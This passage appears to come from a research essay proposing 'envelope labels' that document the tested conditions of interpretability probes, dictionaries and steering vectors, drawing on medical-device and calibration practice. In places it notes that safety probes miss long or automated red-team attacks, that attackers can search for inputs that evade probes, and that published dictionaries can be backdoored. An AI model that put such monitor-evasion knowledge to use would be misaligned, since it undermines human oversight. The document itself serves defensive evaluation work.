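Some makers now advertise such testing. Philips received clearance for a new clip sensor in July 2026, and Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. This overall figure is good, but a buyer would still need the results for each skin-tone band to know whether the sensor works equally well for everyone.

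### Approving changes in advance

A label describes a fixed product, but makers of AI devices want to keep retraining their models. Many devices reach the US market through a *510(k)*, a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new 510(k). For oximeters, the FDA's examples of such changes include a significant change to the algorithm and an extension to children under 12.

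In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*. The maker describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA may require the plan to include updated labelling, performance requirements, and notification if the changed device does not work as intended. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI devices. Each plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

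Suppose a company sells software that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. Its plan allows retraining on images from new X-ray machines, as long as the new version finds at least 92% of fractures in a protected test set and loses no more than 2 points in any age group. A version that reaches 94% overall but loses 5 points in children breaks the plan, so the company can't release it. Adding ankle fractures would be a new use and require a new submission.

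The company has to choose its pass mark before it sees the result, because a team that updates its model and checks the probe's score before setting one will be tempted to accept any score. Duan fixed the criteria before the full run, and the maker of a probe could do the same for its users. The file might come with 2,000 test prompts and an instruction to stop using the probe after any fine-tuning that lowers recall below 80% at the published threshold.

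The fracture company changes its own product, whereas the maker of a probe usually has no part in updating the model. The probe's maker can write the plan, but the user has to carry it out.

### Reference conditions and rated conditions

Metrology, the science of measurement, has separate terms for conditions that a label might otherwise combine. The definitions below paraphrase the third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*. The example is an invented laboratory balance.

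| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring interval | The values an instrument can measure with a specified uncertainty, under defined conditions | 1 g to 200 g, to within 0.002 g |
| Reference operating condition | A condition prescribed for evaluating the instrument or comparing results | 20 °C, on a level stone table |
| Rated operating condition | A condition that must hold during measurement for the instrument to perform as designed | 10 °C to 30 °C, on any level surface |
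| Limiting operating condition | An extreme the instrument must withstand and still work properly when back in its rated conditions | −20 °C to 60 °C in transport |

Room temperature is an *influence quantity* for a balance. The balance doesn't measure temperature, but temperature affects its reading. Text length is likewise an influence quantity for many probes.

Most published results for interpretability artifacts describe performance under reference conditions. For example, Google's scores on short stretches of pretraining text make different dictionaries easy to compare, but users tend to assume the scores also hold under rated conditions such as long chats. Kramár and colleagues' separate results for short, long and multi-turn inputs come closer to what a user needs. Limiting conditions matter less here because running an artifact on the wrong text doesn't damage it.

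### What a calibration certificate contains

A laboratory calibrates an instrument by comparing its readings with known values. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires a calibration certificate to identify the instrument, the method and the date. The certificate must also give each result with its uncertainty, describe any surrounding conditions that influenced the results, and explain how the measurements trace back to recognized standards, usually through a chain of earlier calibrations.

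Three further clauses are useful for artifacts. The first requires a certificate to state that its results relate only to the items calibrated, so a certificate for one thermometer is not evidence about another from the same factory. Kramár and colleagues found that probes of the same design also vary between training runs.

Another clause requires that if the laboratory adjusts or repairs an instrument, the certificate give the results from before and after, where they are available. Suppose a thermometer shows 50.3 °C in a bath at 50.0 °C, and the laboratory corrects it. The new reading shows that the thermometer now works, but the owner also needs the old one to know that measurements since the last calibration may be 0.3 °C too high. A company that refits a stale probe should likewise record how poorly the old one was performing, because it may have missed things it should have flagged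 in months of traffic.

The standard also forbids the laboratory from recommending a date for the next calibration unless the customer has agreed. How soon a thermometer needs recalibrating depends partly on how the customer uses it, which the laboratory doesn't know.

Under 42 CFR part 493, US clinical laboratories must verify a test's calibration at least every six months. They must also do so after major maintenance, after a complete change of reagents that could affect the results, and when control samples drift. An interpretability artifact doesn't wear out, so the six-month rule would be of little use for it. A new checkpoint or chat template is more like a change of reagents, and a set of stored prompts can serve as control samples.

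### When a result is off the scale

The *reportable range* of a laboratory test is the span of results over which the laboratory has established or verified that the test is accurate. To verify calibration, the laboratory measures materials with known values near the bottom, in the middle and near the top of this range.

Suppose a hormone test is calibrated with samples of known concentration from 0 to 400 units, and a patient's sample reads 520. To get that reading, the machine extended its calibration curve past 400, where nobody has checked it. The laboratory therefore reports "greater than 400", which is less informative than 520 but supported by the evidence.

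If the doctor needs a number, a technician can mix one part of the sample with four parts of a neutral liquid and measure again. The diluted sample reads 130, which is within the range, so the original contained 5 × 130 = 650 units. The first reading was too low because the detector had begun to saturate. The laboratory has to show that dilution works for this test, because it is a new procedure. If a second dilution, to one tenth, reads about 65, that gives some reassurance.

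A user could similarly cut a long text into pieces of a length at which the probe has passed testing. This also changes the procedure. Each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm, so the user would need a new threshold and a new test.

Some blood tests have a more dangerous fault called the *hook effect*. At extremely high concentrations, the substance overwhelms the antibodies that detect it, and the reading falls back into the normal range. A laboratory that looked only for results above 400 would miss this. The averaging probe described earlier has a similar fault with attacks buried in very long texts. Users have to check the input as well as the score to catch such cases.

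### A range in many dimensions

A valid range is harder to state for models that predict the toxicity of chemicals than for blood tests, which have a few conditions with clear scales. These models describe each molecule by several *descriptors*, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. Regulators sometimes accept their predictions in place of animal tests.

In 2004 the member countries of the OECD agreed on principles for judging these models. A model should have a defined endpoint (the effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined *applicability domain*, appropriate measures of its fit and predictive power, and a mechanistic explanation if possible. The applicability domain is the range of chemicals and effects for which the model's predictions have a known reliability. Under REACH, the European Union's main law on chemicals, a company can use a prediction in place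 of a test only if the substance lies within the model's applicability domain.

The OECD doesn't prescribe one way to draw the boundary. The simplest is a separate range for each descriptor, but this ignores combinations. A common alternative is *leverage*, which measures how far a chemical lies from the training chemicals, taking account of how their descriptors vary together:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Each row of the matrix X describes one training chemical by the number 1 and its p descriptors, and x describes the new chemical in the same way. For n training chemicals, the average leverage is (p + 1)/n. The usual warning threshold is three times that average:

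h* = 3(p + 1)/n

An equivalent form is easier to interpret:

h = (1 + d²)/n

Here d is the distance from the average training chemical, measured in standard deviations and corrected for correlations. With a single descriptor, the warning appears at about 2.2 standard deviations from the average, regardless of how many training chemicals there are.

Suppose a model has 30 training chemicals and two descriptors, weight and fat solubility, with a correlation of 0.9. Heavier molecules in this set nearly always dissolve better in fat. If z₁ and z₂ are a new chemical's distances from the two averages in standard deviations, then

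d² = (z₁² − 2·0.9·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

The threshold h* is 3·3/30 = 0.30. The training chemicals extend from −2 to +2 on both descriptors.

| New chemical | z₁ | z₂ | Within both ranges? | d² | Leverage | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy and fat-soluble | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes | 2.4 | 0.11 | No |
| Very heavy and very fat-soluble | 3 | 3 | No | 9.5 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Heavy but poorly fat-soluble | 1.5 | −1.5 | Yes | 45 | 1.53 | Yes |

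The last chemical passes both range checks but has by far the highest leverage, because the training data contained no heavy molecules that dissolve poorly in fat. The probe in the earlier example has the same kind of gap, with no result for long Portuguese texts.

Low leverage does not guarantee a good prediction. Leverage is calculated only from the descriptors, so a molecule with a reactive group that none of them captures can have low leverage and still be highly toxic. A chemical with high leverage may also follow the same pattern as the rest, and then its prediction is fine. A warning therefore means that the prediction lacks support, which corresponds to "never tested".

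The threshold also doesn't suit very long lists of numbers. For a list of p numbers, the warning appears when d² exceeds 3p + 2, while ordinary points have values around p if the data are normally distributed. With two descriptors, about one ordinary chemical in 55 exceeds the threshold. With the 2,304 numbers of a Gemma 2 2B activation, ordinary values of d² would cluster around 2,304, with a standard deviation of about 68, and the warning would appear only above 6,914, so a distance check on activations would need a different limit.

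### What carries over to free files

Interpretability artifacts are free, and no agency reviews them before release. If graduate students had to run the equivalent of a 150-person trial before uploading a dictionary, most would probably not upload it. Makers are most likely to adopt the labelling practices that take little effort. A maker already knows the intended use, the test conditions, the tokens they skipped and the failures they saw, and can write these down in an afternoon. For everything else, the maker can borrow the wording used for research products and state that performance is not established.

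Further testing is also much easier for artifacts than for medical devices. An oximeter trial needs volunteers to breathe low-oxygen air while a doctor draws blood from an artery, whereas a user with 1,000 labelled prompts can test a probe in minutes. The laboratory rule that whoever changes a test must validate it therefore suits artifacts better than a review before release. It also gives the testing to the user, who is the only one who knows which model and texts the artifact will be used on.

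Reporting results by group also works for interpretability artifacts, and it often requires no new data. A developer who has tested a probe in six languages can publish recall for each language instead of one average. The oximeter case suggests setting a minimum size for each group, because 20 test prompts in a language, like two dark-skinned volunteers in an oximeter study, are too few to give a reliable result.

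Traceability is harder to apply to interpretability artifacts. Manufacturers can check an oximeter's readings against measurements of arterial blood, but researchers have no accepted reference for deception, so a certificate for a lie detector could not trace its results to one. The detector's maker can only describe how people or models assigned the labels, so that users can judge whether they define deception the same way.

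Medical devices and interpretability artifacts differ most in their inputs. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen saturation, which is a single number, and a ten-step scale covers skin colour well enough for a trial. The maker of an interpretability artifact can likewise state the lowest and highest text length, layer and steering coefficient tested. But topic, style and purpose have no scale, so for these a label can only name the kinds of text tested.

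Another difference from blood tests is that some people who write to a language model try to evade its probes. Google's selected misuse probe missed a far larger share of attacks from automated red teaming than of ordinary short attacks. An attacker can search within every stated range for inputs on which a probe fails, so results on ordinary inputs can't replace a separate test under attack, however wide the range they cover.

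## A label for released artifacts

Interpretability researchers don't appear to have adopted a standard for labelling probes, dictionaries or steering vectors. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) points out that they lack widely enforced standards even for auditing experiments. In its main example, two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that readers couldn't compare them because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop guidelines in public and don't offer a finished set.

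An *envelope label* is a structured statement of an artifact's operating envelope, published with the file. Most fields in the version proposed below address failures described in earlier sections. Some of the wording comes from device labels and calibration certificates, and the label also draws on several kinds of cards designed for other purposes.

### What existing formats offer

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model does, for whom, and how well. An interpretability artifact depends on the model it reads or changes, but a model card has no fixed place to list the layer, token positions, or versions of that model on which the artifact works. This may be one reason why makers of dictionaries often leave these details out.

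In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 300-1, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which has one template for datasets and one for models. The model template has eight main fields, but makers must fill in only the one that identifies the model. The template's definition of a model covers the architecture and parameters but not parts that ship with the model, such as classifiers that screen its output. Someone could document a probe as a small model, but the template would not prompt them to state where the probe reads.

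The draft allows anyone to write a *profile*, which adapts a template to a technical category by adding fields or making optional ones required. Interpretability researchers could therefore publish the envelope label as a profile without waiting for NIST to write one. The draft is voluntary, and NIST intends to submit the final version to the international standards process, so its details may change.

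*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a card for metrics that score explanations of AI decisions. Whoever fills in the card explains when the metric fails and how a method could score well without improving what the metric is supposed to measure. The worked example is a metric that measures how far a model's confidence falls when the parts of an input that an explanation marks as important are deleted. An explanation could score well because deleting those parts makes the input look unnatural. Makers of dictionaries should explain how the same problem could arise with recovered loss, since almost any reconstruction scores well on it. The card has no fields for a model version or a maintainer because it describes a metric rather than a file.

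An Explanation Card accompanies a single explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and advises the applicant to save 100 Deutsche Marks. According to the card, the advice holds as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and a change of job may alter the decision. These conditions are an operating envelope in plain language. The format suits tables of personal data and readers without technical training, but a dictionary with 64,000 latents would need a card for every latent on every text.

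The closest format to a calibration certificate comes from Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, which measures how strongly each neuron in a code-writing model responds to a programming construct, such as a *for* loop. Wilam argues that such a reading counts as a measurement only if it states four things:

- the population of inputs it describes
- its unit, meaning how far the reading moves when someone draws new inputs from the same population
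- evidence, from checks run before use, that the numbers reflect the model's response and not just the choice of inputs or the arithmetic
- for comparisons between training checkpoints, the smallest change it can detect

Wilam runs nine checks on each model before reading it. Two determine whether the readings should be used at all. In one of these, Wilam shuffles the labels that mark which prompts contain the construct, and the real result has to be clearly larger than the shuffled one. The other seven only restrict what a user may claim. For example, lengthening the prompt changed the readings of 49% of the neurons for *for* loops, so Wilam rules out comparing loops across prompts of different lengths. Each model needs its own "licence sentence", which lists the restrictions, and a table lists conditions that Wilam did not measure, such as longer contexts.

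All of this would be useful on an envelope label, but Wilam's method reads neurons directly, so it has no entries for a threshold, a steering coefficient or a downloaded file. Wilam also generated 2,880 prompts for each of 188 constructs, which is more work than most people releasing a single probe would do.

### Fields for every artifact

An asterisk marks the fields that a small research group could fill in within a day.

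| Field | What the maker enters | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model* | Name, exact revision, numerical precision | Results may not survive a model update |
| File* | Name, version and hash | Two files with the same name can differ |
| Site and preprocessing* | Layer and how to count it, component, token positions, prompt template, skipped tokens, scaling | An artifact at the wrong site still returns plausible numbers |
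| Claim* | The contrast or effect that the maker measured | A broad name covers behaviour that nobody tested |
| Tested range | Lowest and highest value of each condition, or the kinds of text, with a result for each | An average can hide a failure on long inputs or in one language |
| Performance* | The result at the recommended setting, its uncertainty, and who measured it | AUROC can hold steady while a threshold fails |
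| Known failures* | Conditions under which the artifact fell short | Users can avoid them or refit the artifact |
| Never tested* | Untested conditions that users are likely to try | Users can see which tests they have to run themselves |
| Revalidate after | Events that void a result, and a pass mark for the new test | Users otherwise set the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Maintainer* | A contact, the date of the last review, and any end of support | Errors come to light after release |

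A name alone doesn't identify a file. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page explains identifiers such as GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which gives the model, the layer, a description (here, the residual stream) and the author's initials. The name is easy to read, but it omits the model revision and would stay the same if someone replaced the file.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates that attackers can tamper with published dictionaries, so a label should record the *hash* of the file that the maker tested. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes it. A matching hash shows that the user has the tested file, but not that the file is safe.

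The entry for the site has to be exact. "Last token" could mean the last token of the prompt or of the model's answer, and the choice can affect how much a probe's performance drops after an update. In a small check of 12 combinations, Duan found that updates lowered AUROC by 0.08 for probes that read the answer and by 0.03 for those that read the prompt.

### Stating the claim

Makers should state whether their claim is causal. If a researcher amplifies a latent and the model's answers change, the test shows that adding the latent's direction affects the answers. To conclude that the model normally uses the latent, the researcher also has to assume that the dictionary found the model's own directions rather than one of many possible ways to divide up the same activations.

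Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked for such assumptions in ten interpretability papers. None had a section that set them out, and five presented a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two. Lin and Liu also report finding no dedicated sections in a larger set of 30 papers, but this evidence is weak because the assessors saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The ten papers were hand-picked, so the results don't show how common the problem is across the field.

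Their remedy would still work well on a label. To make a causal claim, a maker would name the intervention that supports it and the main assumption behind it. A maker who has only measured reconstruction would write "reconstructs activations" and leave causal claims to whoever tests them.

### How much a test can support

A result needs a sample size because small tests can't support strict limits. Suppose a probe raises no false alarms on n harmless texts. The highest false positive rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies

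(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an artifact raises no false alarms on 150 harmless texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be 2%. To support a claim of less than 1%, the maker needs about 300 texts with no false alarms, and to support 0.1%, about 3,000. These numbers hold only if the texts are independent and the maker fixed the threshold on other data. A hundred rewordings of three prompts would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent texts.

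The label should also record who ran the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting the results of AI evaluations, draws on interviews with people who use them. All the interviewees who worked on policy raised the question of whether a result came from the developer or an independent party. An independent result should have its own dated entry, because the tester may have used a later version of the file.

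### Why users can't do all the testing

Some researchers will object that labels are unnecessary because users should always revalidate an artifact themselves. They are right that users should run the final test, as US laboratories must when they modify a blood test.

A user needs the site, the threshold and a pass mark to run a meaningful test. Some failures are also hard to find in a user's own data. A company with no labelled attacks among its long prompts wouldn't discover that an averaging probe misses nearly all attacks of that kind. Without a label on the probe, every other company that downloaded it would have the same problem.

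Günther and colleagues argue that the provider should state what a user may conclude from an explanation. In their loan example, the applicant can't see whether the bank's model behaves erratically near her case, but the bank can check. Similarly, someone who downloads a dictionary can't see which tokens its maker skipped. The label should therefore tell users what the maker already knows and which events require a new test, so they can focus on conditions the maker couldn't anticipate.

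Users also need to know whether anyone still maintains the artifact. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* announced a public interface for steering a model with a dictionary, but the company has since deprecated the interface and its API, according to a notice dated February 2026. A downloaded file keeps working after its maker stops maintaining it, but errors in its label may go uncorrected, so "no longer maintained" is a useful entry.

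### Extra fields for each kind of artifact

The label for a dictionary should give the number of latents and how many are active per token. It should define any tokens the maker excluded and report unexplained variance with and without them. It should give the loss increase in absolute terms, next to the model's normal loss, because recovered loss makes large differences look small. If the release includes explanations of latents, the maker should state which model and texts they come from, and list the latents that someone has tested by steering or switching them off. *SAEBench* has eight measures, but a maker only needs to report those that match the claim.

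For a probe, the label should have extra fields for the training contrast, the prompts that produced that contrast, and who wrote the answers. It should also state how the probe combines token scores and whether the threshold applies to a token, an answer or a whole conversation, since confusing tokens with answers inflated Apollo's first recall figure. For a safety probe, the label should report performance under attack separately. It can also include the user test described earlier, which consists of a few texts with their expected scores.

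A steering vector's label should give the vector's length, the typical length of the activations it changes, the tokens the user adds it to, and whether the maker rescaled it. The label should also include a dose-response table with the share of prompts that moved the wrong way and any side effects, including loss of resistance to jailbreaks where relevant.

The same fields apply when someone steers with a latent from a dictionary. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a web page that assesses dictionary latents against 27 criteria, says that a strong latent typically shifts the text subtly at its usual strength and obviously at five times that strength, while at ten times or more the output becomes repetitive or incoherent. It adds that nobody has systematically measured the lowest strength that works reliably, or the side effects at each strength. A maker who publishes only one multiplier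 doesn't tell users how low or how high they can set the strength.

Mechanistic Validity marks six of its 27 criteria "Not tested", and a label for a particular file should use the same wording. The paper's verdicts can't replace such a label because they apply to latents as a class.

### A completed label for a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary

The label below is for a dictionary of the kind Google recommends for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B. The entries come from Google's card and the paper by McDougall and colleagues. "Not reported" means that neither source gives the information.

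| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | Dictionary with about 64,000 latents and "medium" sparsity |
| Model | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned; exact revision not reported |
| File | Repository gemma-scope-2-4b-it, folder resid_post; hash not on the card |
| Site | Residual stream after layer 17, halfway through the model; the card doesn't state whether numbering starts at 0 |
| Scaling | Not reported; users of the 2024 release feed in raw activations |
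| Tokens skipped in training | Not reported; the 2024 release skipped padding and several special tokens |
| Training text | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data, then chats with prompts from two public collections and answers by Gemma |
| Claim | Approximates each activation as a sum of a few latents |
| Active latents per token | 30 to 60; exact target in the configuration file |
| Tested length | Up to 1,024 tokens |
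| Tested kinds of text | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining data; no separate result for chats |
| Unexplained variance and loss increase | No score that clearly applies to this file |
| Uncertainty | Not reported |
| Known failures | Not reported |
| Results by language or precision | Not reported |
| Results on fine-tuned or compressed models | Not reported |
| Revalidate after | Not reported |
| Maintainer | A named researcher with an email address; end of support not reported |

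Most of what a user needs to load the dictionary is available. The gaps are mainly in the evidence that it works.

An outsider who completes this label has to write "not reported" wherever Google published no result, because Google may still have run the test. Google could replace each of these entries with a result or with "never tested". Even "never tested" would help, because users would know that there is no number to ask for.

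A neat table can also give false assurance. Lan and colleagues warn that a study that passes a checklist may seem more rigorous than it is, and they want any standard to be one consideration among several. The envelope label therefore has no overall grade or "validated" badge. A count of completed fields would also be misleading, because it would treat a missing email address as being as serious as a missing false positive rate.

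A label without a grade can still mislead users, because a maker could choose easy test texts and fill in every field truthfully. Naming the test texts helps experts notice this, and independent results help more, but a hurried user may still see a full table and assume the artifact is reliable. Making the untested conditions as prominent as the good results can reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

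### A shorter label for one of Duan's probes

Duan studied many probes at once, so a label for any one probe has to combine that probe's settings with results for the whole group. This label describes the probe for harmful requests at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and file | Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned, in bfloat16; probe file and hash not reported |
| Site | Residual stream after layer 12, at the last token of the prompt in chat format, ignoring padding |
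| Claim | Separates prompts that the WildGuardMix dataset labels harmful from those it labels harmless |
| Data | At most 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful where possible; 30% for testing |
| Performance | Median AUROC of 0.946 across two models and six layers; this layer not reported |
| Recall at a fixed threshold | Not reported |
| Known failures | Large drops in AUROC, mostly after fine-tuning |
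| Results by length, language or attack | Not reported |
| Revalidate after | Any fine-tuning; spot check after quantization |
| Maintainer | Not reported |

The missing starting recall matters more than the other gaps. Duan reports that recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points for this property, but does not give the value it fell from. A fall from 95% to 85% might be tolerable in a filter, whereas a fall from 40% to 30% would mean that the probe had never caught most harmful requests. The study aimed to measure change, so the omission is reasonable, but anyone deploying the probe would need the starting value.

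The revalidation entry is unusually well supported because Duan tested what happens after updates. Most makers won't have such results, but they can copy the general rule that further training voids a probe's published results and state that they haven't tested that rule on their own probe.

### What a small group can do in a day

The strongest objection to the full label is its cost. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that longer documentation takes more work and is harder to keep current. The minimum label therefore asks only for facts that the maker already has and for an honest list of gaps. For the malware probe in the earlier hypothetical case, it could read:

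> This classifier separates requests to write malware from other coding requests. It was made for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B; the model revision and file hash are below. It reads the output of layer 12, counting from 0, which is `hidden_states[13]` in Transformers. In our own test, at a threshold of 0.62, it caught 180 of 200 malware requests and flagged 4 of 400 harmless ones, all in English and under 2,000 tokens. It often misses requests spread over several messages. We have not tested it on other languages, longer prompts, or fine-tuned or compressed models, or against people trying to evade it. Contact details are below, and this label was last reviewed in May 2026.

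The label would probably take an hour or two to write if the test results already exist. The maker can give raw counts without calculating the uncertainty, because readers can work it out from them. For example, four false alarms in 400 texts are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 2.5%. A maker without test results can write that the performance characteristics "have not been established", a warning taken from US products labelled "For Investigational Use Only".

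Even this much information would improve some releases a lot. The card for *SAEs-BrainMap*, a set of dictionaries from a study that compares models with brains, has little more than the title, links to a paper and code, and a licence. A reader has to open the paper or the code to find out which part of the model the dictionaries read from.

Publishers of large suites, such as Google, can save work by writing one label for what their dictionaries have in common and having a script fill in each file's layer, width and sparsity from its configuration. This would also prevent the kind of copying error that put the wrong model on Google's card. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that a language model could draft the factual entries from a paper and leave the fields that need judgement, such as known failures, to the authors. Someone should still check the draft, since a wrong layer number does more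 harm than a missing one.

Another objection is that users don't read cards. Many load an artifact with one line of code and never open its page. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend publishing documentation in both human-readable and machine-readable forms. If the label is also a small data file, a loading library can compare it with the user's model and warn the user if they don't match. Neuronpedia, which hosts probes, dictionaries and steering vectors, could show the tested range next to the button that steers a model. Hugging Face already automatically warns when a card lacks metadata, as it does for *SAEs-BrainMap*, and could do the same for a missing label.

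Makers also need a reason to fill in the label. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest starting with workshops, where reviewers could ask whether a submission includes a card and whether its main fields contain enough detail. They expect compulsory cards to work best, but would first let authors try them voluntarily. A trial of envelope labels would also show which fields people leave blank, and whether they do so because they lack the answer or because they don't understand the question.

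## Checks that detect use outside the label

An envelope label helps only if someone checks the actual use against it. Software can do much of this checking when it loads the artifact, before the user relies on the results, and while the artifact runs. Checks at loading take little compute and catch setup mistakes. Unfamiliar inputs are much harder to recognize, and detectors for them can raise many false alarms.

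### Checks at loading

A library could run these steps whenever a user loads an artifact:

1. Compute the hash of the artifact's file and compare it with the one on the label.
2. Compare the model's name and exact revision, and the hash of its weights if the label gives one.
3. Compare the layer, the component and the way of counting layers.
4. Compare the numerical precision at which the model is running.
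5. Put a short stored conversation through the user's chat template and compare the resulting token IDs with the stored ones.
6. Run a few stored texts and compare the typical length of the activations with the label.

Comparing token IDs catches changes that comparing template names would miss, such as a new default system message. Comparing the length (norm) of the activations with the typical length on the label catches rescaled activations. If the label gives 100 and the user measures 98, the scale is probably right, but a measurement of 200 would be a reason to look for a fault. This check can miss a wrong layer, because activations in neighbouring layers often have similar lengths.

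The library should stop if the file or site is wrong, since none of the published results would apply. A different checkpoint or precision may be intentional, so the library can show the label's entry for it (passed, failed or never tested) and let the user continue.

### Reference inputs

Reference inputs are short texts for which the maker publishes the artifact's output. They can catch errors that the loading checks miss, including a layer that is off by one:

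1. The maker stores about ten texts as token IDs, together with the artifact's output for each.
2. The maker runs them on several acceptable setups, such as different graphics cards and batch sizes, and publishes the largest difference as the tolerance.
3. The user runs the same texts and checks that every output is within the tolerance.

Requiring identical outputs would be too strict. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) explain that computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests a server is handling. They cite a test in which a Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most likely token, and produced 80 different texts.

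Karvonen and colleagues wanted to check whether a company hosting a model is running the version it advertises. They pooled results from all the setups they considered acceptable and flagged only differences outside that range. They also used a random projection to reduce activations to short fingerprints, which detected 4-bit compression from two output tokens with an AUROC above 0.999. A maker could publish similar fingerprints to help users detect when a model has been compressed without their knowledge.

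The label for the malware probe in the earlier example might list scores of 0.93 and 0.04 for two reference texts, with a tolerance of 0.01. A team that reads from the wrong layer might get 0.71 and 0.22, and would know to look for a fault before screening real requests.

The best outputs to compare for a dictionary are the reconstruction error and the strongest latents, because rounding can switch weak latents on or off. For a steering vector, the next-token probabilities at the recommended coefficient are better than generated text, because one different token can change all the text after it.

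A fine-tuned model will often fail this check even if the artifact still works on it, because fine-tuning changes the model's activations. The user can run the reference inputs on the original model to confirm the setup, then test the artifact on the fine-tuned model.

### Acceptance tests on local examples

Matching the reference outputs shows that the user has reproduced the maker's setup, but not that the artifact works on the user's own texts. An acceptance test measures that:

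1. Take the pass mark from the label, or set one before seeing any results.
2. Draw examples at random from the intended use and label them. Leave out any that helped to choose the threshold.
3. Run the artifact at the threshold or coefficient that will be used in practice.
4. Count missed positives and false alarms separately, for each important group of inputs.

By the 3/n rule given earlier, a test without failures needs about 300 independent trials to support a limit of 1%. A test that allows some failures has to be larger. The table gives the number of trials needed to support each limit with 95% confidence:

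| Failures | Limit of 10% | Limit of 5% | Limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

To show that a probe catches at least 90% of attacks, a user needs to test it on 29 attacks with no misses, or 46 with one. Each group needs its own count. If 300 harmless texts are spread evenly over five languages, the 60 in each language can support a limit on the false-positive rate no lower than 5%.

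The smallest test is often a poor choice, because a good artifact can easily fail it. A probe with a true false positive rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of producing no false alarms in 299 trials, but a 93% chance of producing at most three in 773 trials. The user has to choose the size of the test in advance, since adding trials until the result looks good makes the confidence level meaningless.

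Users of dictionaries also need a measure that gives nearly the same result when repeated. Chanin used five runs on one Gemma 2 dictionary to estimate how far apart two single-run scores must be before the difference is likely to be real. The estimate is 0.016 for a score of how well explanations predict when latents are active, and 0.035 for classification with a single latent. If a user's explanation score is 0.01 below the published one, noise alone could account for the difference.

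### Signals to monitor during use

Software can easily check some of the label's conditions for every input by counting a conversation's tokens and turns, detecting its language, and comparing the results with the tested range. This would catch the 900,000-token attacks that Google's averaging probe scored as harmless.

Topic and style are harder to check, so researchers look for signs of unfamiliar text in the activations. The four usual measures are:

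| Measure | Formula | Possible meaning of an unusual value |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm | ‖x‖ | Special token or changed scale |
| Relative reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² / V | Content that the dictionary can't represent |
| Number of active latents | Count of i with fᵢ > 0 | Content that takes many latents to describe |
| Mahalanobis distance | d² = (x − μ)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(x − μ) | Combination of values that is rare in normal text |

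V is the average of ‖x − x̄‖² on normal text, so the second measure is a single-token version of unexplained variance. In the last formula, μ and S are the mean and covariance of activations on normal text, and the small number λ prevents directions with almost no variation from dominating the result. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this form because the formula needs no labelled data. The formula measures the same kind of distance as leverage, but the user has to set the alarm level from real activations.

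The first token of a text often has a huge norm, so a norm check should give it a separate limit or skip it. The number of active latents is uninformative if the dictionary always keeps exactly 100, as the Qwen-Scope dictionaries do.

Averaging activations over a text before computing the distance can also hide unusual activations, as *AP-OOD* (2026) points out. For example, if one number in the activation is 0 for every token of a normal text but alternates between −3 and 3 in a strange one, both averages are 0.

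### More latents and larger errors on unfamiliar text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, tested these signals on a small GPT-2 that they had trained only on simple stories without typos, so they knew exactly what was unfamiliar to it. They fitted dictionaries to the model's activations, then added typos to a growing share of the words. When every word had a typo, the number of different latents active in a text rose by nearly 30% at layer 6.

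They combined the latents and the reconstruction error into one "energy score":

F = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ fᵢ · log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

Here, s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which latent i is active. A latent active on half of the examples adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1 in 1,000 has a weight of 6.9. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, 558.0 for modern poetry, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

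Suresh and colleagues also compared the score with two older measures. The table gives the AUROC for telling texts with typos from clean ones:

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

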